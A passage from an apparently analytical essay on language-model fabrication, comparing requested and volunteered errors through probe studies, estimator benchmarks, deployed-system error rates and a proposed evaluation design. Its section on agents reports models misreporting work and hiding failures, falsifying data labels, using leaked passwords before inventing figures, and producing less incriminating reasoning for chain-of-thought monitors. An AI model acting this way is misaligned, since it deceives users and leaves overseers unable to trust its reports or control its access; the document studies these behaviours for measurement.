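Two other studies located a signal in the hidden state just before a reply begins, and both used short prompts.

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, gave Llama 3 8B questions and brief requests about real and invented things in eight categories, including proteins, airports and celebrities. Typical prompts asked for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", a definition of the word "Brindish" or a short biography of a named person. They call the resulting fabrications spontaneous because they did not write any part of the model's reply, but every prompt asked about the invented thing.

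Ardoin and colleagues trained a classifier only on the celebrity prompts, and it distinguished real from invented things in the other seven categories with 91.5% to 99% accuracy. Shifting the hidden state along the direction they found also reduced confabulation about invented things, while moderate shifts left answers about real ones largely intact. They interpret confabulation as mainly a reaction to the prompt, with the rest of the reply following from that reaction.

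That seems right for a biography of someone who doesn't exist. Once the model treats "Zahir Mansour" as a famous pianist, everything it adds about him will be false. The biography prompts also provide evidence about volunteered details, since they don't specify which facts to include, and the same signal worked for them and for direct questions. But a judge gave each reply a single label according to whether it invented anything about the subject, so the study can't explain how a model adds one false detail to a mostly accurate profile of a real person.

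Kazei put 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema to three small models and cut off their replies at 64 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. In predicting whether the model would refuse or answer incorrectly, a probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier given only the question and its category. The advantage was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the normal variation between test runs.

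Kazei then took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed Qwen's hidden state toward refusal. In 97% of cases the reply now opened with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only 30% of the replies were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Supplying the opening words directly, without changing the hidden state, had about the same effect. The signal thus seems to control how the reply starts. A model could be right to start a profile rather than refuse, because it knows something about the subject, and still invent details later. Neither study follows the signal into the later text, so neither tests the mid-text hypothesis.

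Kazei's results also narrow the hypothesis. Qwen appears to answer by default. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended, and a search through 32,768 features found none that marked confabulation. Kazei suggests that a model's default depends on how developers train it after pretraining. A model that doesn't decline by default has no such safeguard to lose partway through a text.

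Provoked errors may not share a single signal. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides hallucinations by whether they draw on what the model has learned about the subject, not by whether anyone asked for the fact. After training on errors unrelated to that knowledge, Llama refused 82% of new cases of the same type but only 28% of cases where the error drew on it. The Karpathy answer, which named a paper from his own field, looks like an error that draws on such knowledge.

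### One estimator for every task?

If one uncertainty estimator detected fabrications equally well in short answers and long text, that would be some evidence of a shared cause. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 estimators on the three HalluLens tests and a fourth task that used replies based on supplied documents. The table shows the average AUC across three older models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2) for four of the estimators and for a count of the tokens in the reply.

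| Score | What it measures | Short answers | Long text | Invented things | Supplied documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | How far the likely alternatives to each token would contradict it | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Semantic density | How close the reply's meaning is to that of other sampled replies | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| LUQ | How well sampled replies support one another | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
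| Attention score | How strongly each token attends to itself | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Reply length | Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

No estimator did well on everything. Claim-conditioned probability came closest, but its AUC on long text was 0.62, not much better than guessing. When Agnimo and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the task, the estimators' rankings were almost unrelated (an agreement of about 0.1, where 1 means identical rankings). Rankings for the same task agreed more across models, at 0.30 to 0.71.

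This variation doesn't match the distinction between provoked and spontaneous fabrication. Questions about real facts and questions about invented things both provoke fabrications, yet semantic density scores 0.75 on the first and 0.42 on the second. That drop is twice the one between short answers and long text. Length also explains part of the variation. On questions about invented things, a token count does nearly as well as the best estimator, presumably because a reply that accepts the invention tends to be longer than a refusal.

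Scoring long text creates another problem. Agnimo and colleagues count a long reply as an error if its F1 score, measured against a target of 32 supported claims, is below 0.5. A reply with ten claims, all true, scores 0.48 and counts as an error, so the estimators were partly predicting how much a model would write. The estimators also gave each reply one overall score, whereas IUQ scores each claim separately.

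*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison, covering 16 detectors and 17 datasets. None of the datasets involves long factual writing from memory, so the results bear only indirectly on volunteered details. They do show how much a detector's accuracy can vary between tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, a probe named SAPLMA scored 0.93 on an agent's use of tools, 0.81 on question answering and 0.67 on summaries. Each dataset had its own training portion, so the low score on summaries reflects errors that are harder to detect or harder to label, rather than a failure to transfer from other tasks.

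### Detecting invented names as the model writes

Testing transfer requires a different experiment, in which researchers train a detector on one format and test it on another. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, using probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes.

The prompts came from LongFact and LongFact++, a set ten times as large that includes biographies of famous people, requests for citations and questions about court cases. They included an added instruction to give as many specific details as possible. The model therefore volunteered most of the details in its replies, in that nobody asked for those particular ones, but the instruction put unusual pressure on it to be specific.

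Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates and other entities in each reply and searched the web for them. It labeled each one as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test, the labeler caught 81% of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered entities.

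The simple version of the probe uses the hidden state near the model's last layer to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invented entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because only some may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A stronger version also makes small adjustments to the model. AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B compare the probe with semantic entropy, which samples several replies and measures how widely they differ in meaning.

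| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

All three methods did better on short answers. When the stronger probe is allowed to wrongly flag 10% of supported entities, it catches 95% of the invented ones in trivia answers and 72% in LongFact. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. Because the method focuses on entities, it can also miss false claims about real ones. In the false claim that Renshaw studied at Bedford College, for example, the college is real and only her connection to it is invented. The labeler sometimes marked longer phrases to catch such errors, but the method was not designed for them.

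To test transfer, the researchers trained simple probes on Llama 3.1 8B using either long text or trivia answers alone. On trivia answers, the probes trained on long text came within 0.05 AUC of those trained on trivia. On long text, the probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long text, regardless of how many training examples they had. The main version of the long-text probe for this model scored about 0.85 on long text. If the simple long-text probes matched that, the trivia probes scored about 0.75. Simple measures based on token probabilities did about as well.

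Transfer worked well in one direction, so provoked and spontaneous fabrications share at least part of their signal. Yang and colleagues trained models to admit ignorance, and that training likewise carried over better from long answers to single questions than the other way round.

The failure of trivia-trained probes on long text could reflect an additional cause of error in long text, but it could easily have a more ordinary explanation. Each reply in the trivia data has one labeled entity and little other text. A long answer contains many names, dates and citations, along with much ordinary text that a trivia-trained probe hasn't learned to ignore. The long-text probes may also have learned some of the labeler's systematic errors, which would raise their scores on a test marked by the same labeler. The difference in subject matter is a less likely explanation, because the main probes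 did as well on medical answers, which were not in their training data, as on LongFact.

Classifiers can also fail to transfer in just one direction where nobody would suspect separate causes. In the study by Ardoin and colleagues, a classifier trained on celebrity prompts was 91.5% accurate on medical prompts, but one trained on medical prompts was only 50% accurate on celebrity prompts, no better than chance, evidently because the medical examples were worse training material.

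Another result from Obeso and colleagues casts doubt on whether their probes detect what causes errors at all. A probe that read one model's hidden states could find invented entities in a different model's text, typically with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. The reading model had not produced the errors, so the probe must rely largely on how plausible the text is given what that model knows. This is useful for detection but reveals little about how the writing model came to make the error.

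The transfer test also changes both length and elicitation, since the trivia answers are short and requested, while the details in the long texts are mostly volunteered. A cleaner test would use profiles of equal length in which a model invents the same kind of detail, such as a birthplace, but only half of the prompts ask for it. If a probe trained on the requested birthplaces failed on the volunteered ones, neither length nor subject could explain the failure. The hidden states might still differ only because the prompts did. To show that the two kinds of fabrication have separate causes, researchers would need to find a double dissociation inside the model, with one signal that affects only volunteered falsehoods and another that affects only false answers.

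## Fabrication observed in deployed systems

Developers hold records of real conversations, so they can observe chatbots much as carers observe patients in daily life. These records can show what models fabricate in reply to the requests people actually make, whereas benchmarks and experiments use prompts written by researchers.

### Grading replies to everyday prompts

The GPT-5 system card, the safety report OpenAI published with that model in August 2025, describes a test of several models with web browsing enabled, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access then identified the factual claims in each reply and marked minor and major errors.

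The table shows the rates from OpenAI's chart of this test alongside the same models' results on SimpleQA, which they answered without web access. OpenAI gives percentages but not the number of conversations used to calculate them.

| Model | False claims | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply | Wrong answers on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 40% |
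| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 47% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 52% |

By these figures, o3 averaged slightly more than one false claim per reply, while GPT-5's reasoning version averaged about one every three replies.

Between o3 and GPT-5's reasoning version, false claims in everyday replies fell by nearly two-thirds, a much larger improvement than SimpleQA results would have predicted. Wrong answers to SimpleQA questions fell only from 46% to 40%. Browsing may explain part of the difference, since the models could browse for the everyday replies but not for SimpleQA. It can't explain all of it, because false claims in biographies written without browsing fell even more sharply.

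This contrast bears on whether provoked and spontaneous fabrication respond to different remedies. OpenAI reports that it especially tried to reduce errors on open-ended prompts when it trained GPT-5, and errors fell much further there than on short questions. That looks like half of a double dissociation; the other half would be a remedy that mainly reduces errors on short questions. However, the short questions came from SimpleQA, which is deliberately hard for OpenAI's models, so the remaining errors may be unusually difficult to remove. GPT-5 could also have improved its biographies by leaving out doubtful details, without knowing many more facts.

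### One model, two error rates

OpenAI published new figures with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The website Aigazine lists them for three reasoning models:

| Model | False claims | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5's share of false claims was now a quarter of what it had been in August, but more of its replies contained a major error. If its replies still made about 7.5 claims each, 100 replies would have contained about 34 false claims in the first measurement and eight in the second. Yet the number of replies with a major error rose from five to seven. Something besides the model's accuracy must have changed, such as the prompts, the grader or the way the grader split replies into claims, so figures from different system cards can't show a trend.

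Even the December figures support different summaries. Aigazine reports that hallucinations fell by roughly 30 to 40 percent, while OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

Later results are harder to turn into a rate. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. This relative reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 4.75%, or from 1% to 0.475%.

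When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users had flagged for errors, it also measured whether the new reply repeated the reported error. Astra repeated the error less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference was largest at settings that allow little reasoning time. OpenAI expects error rates to be much higher in these conversations than in ordinary use, so these rates can't replace the earlier measurements.

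### Invented court cases

Court records also document fabrication, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that a filing cites. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so the count can't be converted into a rate. It could grow because more people use AI, because courts check more carefully, or because the models make more errors.

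An invented precedent is provoked if a lawyer asked the model for precedents, and spontaneous if the lawyer asked only for help with the wording of an argument. The prompts in *Mata* are public, and they show that the lawyer asked ChatGPT for case law supporting his position and then for more cases. He also asked whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. The best-known example of invented citations is therefore mostly provoked fabrication.

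*“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that unreleased OpenAI models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting services so that they could cite it. Checking that a cited source exists may therefore not always be enough, since a reader who followed such a citation would find a real file that the model itself had uploaded.

### Clinical notes and speech transcripts

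Some doctors use language models to turn a conversation with a patient into a written note. In a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of generated notes against transcripts of the consultations. They found fabricated content in 1.47% of the sentences and classed 44% of those fabrications as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. This was an experiment, so the rate in working clinics could differ.

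Fabrications can appear in many notes even when the rate per sentence is low. If 1.47% of sentences contained a fabrication and errors were independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would have at least one.

A note normally has a section for the examination, although nobody asks the model whether the patient's chest was clear. If the doctor examined nothing, the model should leave that section empty or record that there was no examination. An invented finding there resembles Ida Renshaw's birth year, because the note's format almost requires a finding. An invented remark about the patient's holiday would be more clearly spontaneous.

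Speech transcription is even less of a request for facts, since the program only has to write down what was said. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, through OpenAI's Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these fabrications were harmful, for example because they described violence. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a knife and several killings.

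Whisper invented sentences more often in recordings with longer stretches without speech. The pauses are a trigger but not a request for information, much as the food and company at a dinner table may prompt a patient's false story. The invented sentences are therefore among the clearest examples of spontaneous fabrication in deployed systems. They are also easy to prove false by checking the recording. The figures describe Whisper in 2023, not current transcription software.

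### Agents that misreport their work

A fact-checker with web access can't tell whether an agent really ran a test. Checking that claim requires a log of the agent's actions.

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 had claimed to run Python code, although it had no tool for doing so. When testers questioned it, the model claimed to have used a laptop outside the chat. If the user had asked only for a result, the first claim was spontaneous. The claim about the laptop was provoked, because it answered a question about how the model had done the work. Transluce deliberately searched for such behavior, so its examples don't show how common it was.

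OpenAI later estimated how often what it calls deception, a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, occurs in everyday use. It used another model to check o3's and GPT-5's chains of thought, the working notes a reasoning model writes before its reply. In a large set of representative conversations, this monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

When OpenAI tested the monitor on conversations with known labels, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The 81% may not hold in everyday use, where deception may be much rarer. If the monitor wrongly flagged one honest response in 100, false flags would make up nearly half of the 2.1% reported for GPT-5.

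The flags also cover behavior other than fabrication. In one category, GPT-5 decided not to cite sources although its instructions required citations. It often had nothing relevant to cite, so omitting citations may have been better than including them.

Everyday use and deliberate tests can give opposite results. OpenAI also ran its monitors on conversations from trials before GPT-5.2's release, and compared that model with GPT-5.1 on several tests:

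| Setting | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had previously led to deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, flexible answer format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

In the missing-image tests, the testers removed a chart and asked the model about it anyway. Some prompts also required a format, such as "Only output an integer", which left no room to say that the chart was missing. These fabrications are strongly provoked. The format made a large difference to GPT-5.2 but hardly any to GPT-5.1, so the effect depends on the model as well as the prompt.

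The coding result is less clear. When the task didn't match the existing code, GPT-5.2 tended to build everything from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably harmless because the model didn't claim success without trying. GPT-5.2 did worse than before on several tests but better in real conversations, perhaps because people rarely ask about missing images or set impossible tasks.

### False reports in current models

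In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra when both used their maximum reasoning effort. The misrepresentations included reporting actions and checks that the model had not completed. In a second test, where tasks needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to tempt the models into dishonesty, and ran both tests without the developer instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products. Neither test measures how often users receive a false report.

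In a simulation closer to everyday work, OpenAI used 54,218 past tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra and Sol each write a new one, while another program simulated the results of their tool use. A monitor then rated misbehavior from 0 to 4.

It rated 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's at 1 or 2. Overstated confidence and exaggerated success are typical low-severity behaviors, but these flags also cover other misconduct, such as cheating on a task. The share of Astra's tasks with a false report is therefore probably well below 13.6%. More serious flags were rare, with 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. The four examples OpenAI published from Astra's serious cases concern unauthorized access and permissions, not false statements.

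The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge model asked to tell the original continuation from Astra's new one chose wrongly 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Still, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, so it may behave differently when doing real work.

OpenAI's newer models seem to report some problems less reliably. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a news report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures.

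An agent that writes "all tests passed" when one failed has fabricated a result. Leaving out the failed test can be just as misleading, but it is an omission because the agent makes no false claim. A rate that combines omissions and fabrications doesn't show how often an agent made something up.

OpenAI's published results also don't separate claims the agent volunteered from claims it made in reports that the user requested or a coding assistant's standing instructions required.

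Follow-up questions can lead a model to repeat a falsehood about its work. The safety lab Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some cases, Astra then withheld a correction or repeated its false claims when questioned. The false labels and the repeated claims were both provoked, because the labels were part of the assigned task and the claims answered questions.

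### Agents that act on invented facts

An agent's fabrication can affect what it does next. During a long task, an agent may summarize its earlier work and rely on that summary once the full record no longer fits in its input. If it wrongly writes that it has backed up a database, it may then delete the original. Schnider's patients also acted on false ideas. The woman in Bern, for example, left a test session to watch her children.

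The patient's leaving the room is good evidence that she believes her story. An agent's next step is weaker evidence of belief, because its task requires it to keep going and its summary may be the only record it has. It would use a false entry just as it would a true one. People can also remove a false entry by deleting the summary, as Dixit and colleagues did with their agents' notes, or by comparing it with the log, whereas no one can delete a patient's false belief about the present.

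Some agents' fabrications also do not meet the clinical definition of confabulation, which excludes intent to deceive. Constantin describes an internal OpenAI model that was answering questions about company earnings. It searched public code for leaked passwords to data services and used one, but still could not get the figures, so it made them up. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without disclosing it.

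Whether a model can intend to deceive is disputed, but an instruction to conceal an invention is very different from a patient's sincere mistake. The earnings figures were provoked, because the model was asked for them. Both incidents involved unreleased models or training runs, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens in products.

### Errors that never enter the count

Most records of everyday use include only errors that somebody noticed and reported. Users probably notice provoked fabrications more often, because they asked for the fact and are likely to use it. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 provoked and 100 spontaneous fabrications, and users report 30 of the provoked ones and 5 of the spontaneous ones. About 86% of the reported errors would be provoked, even though the two kinds were equally common. OpenAI's collection of user-reported errors could easily have this bias.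 Court records have a different bias, because an invented case is much easier to detect than a slightly distorted account of a real one.

Automated monitoring doesn't depend on users' reports, but it has other limitations. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. If monitoring flags fewer false reports, then, the model may be making fewer of them, or its reasoning may reveal fewer of them. OpenAI also chose the prompts, built the graders and decided which results to publish for its own models. This could have biased the findings, just as the first Dutch raters could have been biased by knowing which patients had Korsakoff's syndrome.

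Outside observers often can't tell whether a fabrication was provoked or spontaneous because they don't have the prompt. A false precedent in a court filing looks the same whether the lawyer asked for a supporting case or only for better wording. Medical notes and code reports are equally hard to classify when nobody keeps the instructions that produced them. OpenAI has the prompts and replies for its measurements of ChatGPT, so it could divide GPT-5's 4.5% error rate into errors in requested claims and errors in volunteered ones.

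## Evaluation designs that capture both kinds

OpenAI could split its own error rates by whether users had asked for each fact, but outside evaluators have to elicit both kinds of fabrication themselves. Comparing a question benchmark with a biography test helps only a little, because the two cover different facts. In a better design, evaluators prompt a model about the same topics in several ways, label each claim by whether the prompt asked for it, and then question the model about the details it volunteered.

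### Topics and prompts

Ida Renshaw would be a poor test topic because so little about her survives that nobody can show whether her ink was green. A good topic is fully documented, but it need not be well known. Suppose hardly anyone has heard of Tansy Bridge, an imaginary footbridge, but its drawings, accounts and council minutes all survive. An evaluator could use them to check almost any claim about the bridge.

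For real topics of this sort, the evaluator collects the records in a file before running any model. A claim that contradicts the file is false. If the file doesn't cover a claim, the evaluator searches the web and, if the claim still lacks support, puts it in a separate group.

The topics should range from famous to obscure, since error rates depend heavily on obscurity. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used the most and least viewed Wikipedia pages, which leaves out moderately viewed ones. *HalluLens* covers the whole range by sorting pages into ten groups by how central they are in Wikipedia, a proxy for how often their content appears in training text. Two hundred topics, with 40 in each of five groups, would be a reasonable start.

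Answers about invented topics are easier to grade, but these topics can't replace obscure real ones. In a side experiment, *HalluHard* asked models about little-known artworks and research papers and about made-up ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was made up, and had more trouble with the real ones. A test that uses only invented items could therefore make a model look more careful than it is.

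Each topic needs these prompts, every one in a new conversation:

- **Direct questions**, such as "When did Tansy Bridge open?" Five per topic give 1,000 in all. The evaluator should write them from the file without picking out the ones that models get wrong, which would inflate the rate of provoked fabrication.
- **An open request**, such as "Write a short history of Tansy Bridge."
- **A task with no factual aim**, such as "Write an invitation to a summer picnic beside Tansy Bridge."

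The model should choose the length of its response in the main run, because a fixed length can force it to pad or invent. A second run at a fixed length would show how much of any difference between models comes from one writing more.

### Requested, expected or volunteered

After splitting the responses into claims and checking them, the evaluator labels each claim. Two people do this independently, without knowing which model wrote the text or whether the claim is true. Otherwise a strange falsehood might look more "volunteered" than an ordinary fact of the same kind. They list what the prompt asks for before they read the response, and apply written rules to the awkward cases:

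| Case | Label |
|---|---|
| The prompt names the fact | Requested |
| A standing instruction calls for it, such as "always give dates" | Requested |
| The prompt doesn't name it, but this type of text nearly always includes it, such as the opening year in a history of a bridge | Expected |
| The user asks for a year and the model gives a full date | Year requested, day and month volunteered |
| The model explains its answer, and the user didn't ask why | Volunteered |
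| The model adds any other detail | Volunteered |

Raw agreement between the raters can mislead because most claims in long texts are volunteered. If each rater labels 80% of claims as volunteered and 20% as something else, they will agree on 68% by chance. An observed agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of 0.75, which is good but leaves some disagreement. Once the raters can apply the rules consistently, a language model can label the remaining claims, provided it agrees with the human raters about as often as they agree with each other.

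### Figures to report

Suppose an evaluator runs the protocol on two imaginary models, Alder and Birch. Each answers 1,000 direct questions and writes 400 longer texts (200 histories and 200 invitations). "False" here includes claims that neither the file nor a search supported, though a published report should also list these separately. Expected claims, and guesses the model marked as such, belong in separate rows.

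| Measure | Calculation | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provoked rate | False answers ÷ direct questions attempted | 70 ÷ 700 = 10% | 190 ÷ 950 = 20% |
| Abstention rate | Questions declined ÷ questions asked | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |
| Spontaneous rate | False volunteered claims ÷ all volunteered claims | 720 ÷ 8,000 = 9% | 150 ÷ 5,000 = 3% |
| Volunteered falsehoods per 1,000 words | False volunteered claims ÷ thousands of words | 720 ÷ 120 = 6 | 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5 |
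| Longer texts with a volunteered falsehood | Texts with at least one ÷ all longer texts | 220 ÷ 400 = 55% | 60 ÷ 400 = 15% |
| Useful true claims per longer text | Supported and relevant claims ÷ longer texts | 16 | 11 |

Alder is more reliable for answering questions and Birch for writing longer texts, so a museum should probably choose Alder for a visitor chatbot and Birch for leaflets. Pooling answers and volunteered claims into a single error rate would hide this difference. The pooled rate is 9.1% for Alder and 5.7% for Birch, even though Birch gives false answers twice as often as Alder when it attempts a question.

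The other rows show the trade-offs behind each model's accuracy. Alder avoids some errors by declining 30% of the questions, and gives fewer correct answers than Birch (630 against 760). Birch's longer texts contain about a third fewer useful facts than Alder's. Without the last row, a model could get a perfect score on longer texts by making no checkable claims.

Real models can reverse in the same way, as Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o did in *HalluLens*.

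### Asking about volunteered details

The final step is to turn volunteered claims into questions and ask the same model those questions in a fresh session, as *IUQ* did. Another model should write the questions, and the evaluator should check the answers against the file. The evaluator should ask what the bridge is made of before asking where its timber came from, because the second question gives away the answer to the first.

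Suppose people have checked 1,000 of Alder's volunteered claims and found 90 false. Alder then answers one question about each:

| | Correct when asked | Declines when asked | False when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True when volunteered** (910) | 775 | 100 | 35 |
| **False when volunteered** (90) | 27 | 40 | 23 |

The 775 claims in the top left are facts that Alder states correctly either way. The 23 in the bottom right are wrong either way, so the likely problem is missing or mistaken knowledge. An outside source would help more with these than a change of format.

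Alder got 27 claims wrong in the text but right when asked. It may have known some of these facts and failed to use them, but it got others right by luck. If a model picked at random between the right date and a wrong one every time it mentioned a bridge, half the false dates in its text would come out right when asked, and half the true ones would come out wrong. The evaluator should therefore compare the 27 with the 35 claims that were right in the text but wrong when asked. The two numbers are similar, so being asked doesn't seem to make Alder's answers more accurate.

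Alder does decline to answer more often about details it got wrong, at about 44% (40 of 90), than about those it got right, at 11% (100 of 910). Deleting every detail that Alder declines to confirm would remove nearly half the falsehoods, but also about a ninth of the true claims. The difference in rates is also what we would expect if a safeguard works for direct questions and fails in longer text. When the records don't contain the answer, as with Renshaw's ink, declining is the right response.

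Alder is wrong on 58 of the 860 questions it attempts here (6.7%), compared with 10% of the direct questions written from the file. If the two sets of questions are about equally obscure, a gap like this suggests that the model tends to volunteer facts it can recall.

### Margins of error

Alder's 8,000 volunteered claims aren't 8,000 independent pieces of evidence, because errors tend to occur together. One text about an unfamiliar bridge may contain a dozen. The simplest remedy is to resample whole responses. Because each topic here produces several responses, it is better still to resample whole topics:

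1. Draw 200 topics at random from the original 200, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every response about each topic drawn, and recalculate all the rates.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Ignoring the clustering can make results look far too precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Alder's spontaneous rate is 9%, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points if every claim is treated as independent. If claims in the same text had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be about 1.1 points.

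Comparing the models topic by topic also helps, since some topics will be hard for both. If each model's rate has a standard error of 1 point and the models are tested on separate sets of topics, the difference between their rates has a standard error of 1.4 points. If they are tested on the same topics and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, that standard error falls to 1 point. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, handles both grouped and paired results.

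Checking more claims per topic can't make up for having too few topics. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual margins of error based on the normal distribution when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. By that standard, even 200 topics is a little low, no matter how many claims they yield.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An automatic judge misses some false claims and wrongly flags some true ones. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. Applied to false claims, it is:

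true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and flags 11.75% of Alder's volunteered claims and 7.25% of Birch's. The corrected rates are:

- Alder: (0.1175 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 9%
- Birch: (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 3%

The uncorrected figures make Alder look 1.6 times as error-prone as Birch, when it is three times as error-prone. Two-thirds of the claims flagged in Birch's texts are true.

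The correction depends on good estimates of the judge's accuracy, which can differ between models. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the judge for questions about images caught 78.3% of the contradictions and passed 82.3% of the cases without one. If those rates applied to every model, the correction would lower the share of GPT-5's responses with a contradiction from 35% to 29% and raise Grok 4 Fast's from 78% to over 99%. It is hard to believe that nearly every response from Grok 4 Fast contains a contradiction, so the judge probably isn't equally accurate for both models.

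In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one judge's quality on biology exam questions was 0.38 for a Qwen model's answers but only 0.09 for a Gemma model's. Quality here is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is also the denominator of the correction formula. Applying a single correction to both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring and reporting the judge's quality for each model. The margin of error should also include uncertainty from the human-labeled claims used to measure that quality, which the evaluator resamples separately from the test claims.

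Rare falsehoods are also hard to measure precisely. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human-labeled items narrow the range of uncertainty to under ten points, which is still far too wide for a model like Birch. With a judge tested on 200 true and 100 false claims, their formula gives a margin of error of about 3.9 points on a rate of 3%. Almost all of that margin comes from uncertainty about how often the judge flags true claims.

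Having people recheck every flagged claim is more efficient. The judge would flag about 363 of Birch's 5,000 claims, and reviewers would confirm 120 of them as false. Dividing 120 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.8 gives an estimate of 150 false claims, or 3% of the total. If the evaluator had measured that sensitivity on 100 false claims, the remaining uncertainty about the judge would widen the estimate only to a range of about 2.7% to 3.3%.

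An evaluator checking Birch's claims at random would have to check more than 3,000 to find 100 false ones. The evaluator can instead plant errors in true claims, although these may be easier to spot than Birch's own errors.

Rechecking is also essential for the table of volunteered and asked claims. This judge would wrongly flag about 45 of Alder's 910 true claims as false. Alder would answer correctly when asked about most of them, so they would be counted as false when volunteered but correct when asked, and would outnumber the 27 claims that belong in that group.

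### How many responses are enough?

If none of 300 responses to invitations contains a volunteered falsehood, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of responses. To measure a share of about 2% to within one percentage point, the evaluator needs roughly 750 responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with falsehoods in 2% of its responses and one with 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 1,140 responses from each. A few dozen would be enough to distinguish Alder, at 55%, from Birch, at 15%.

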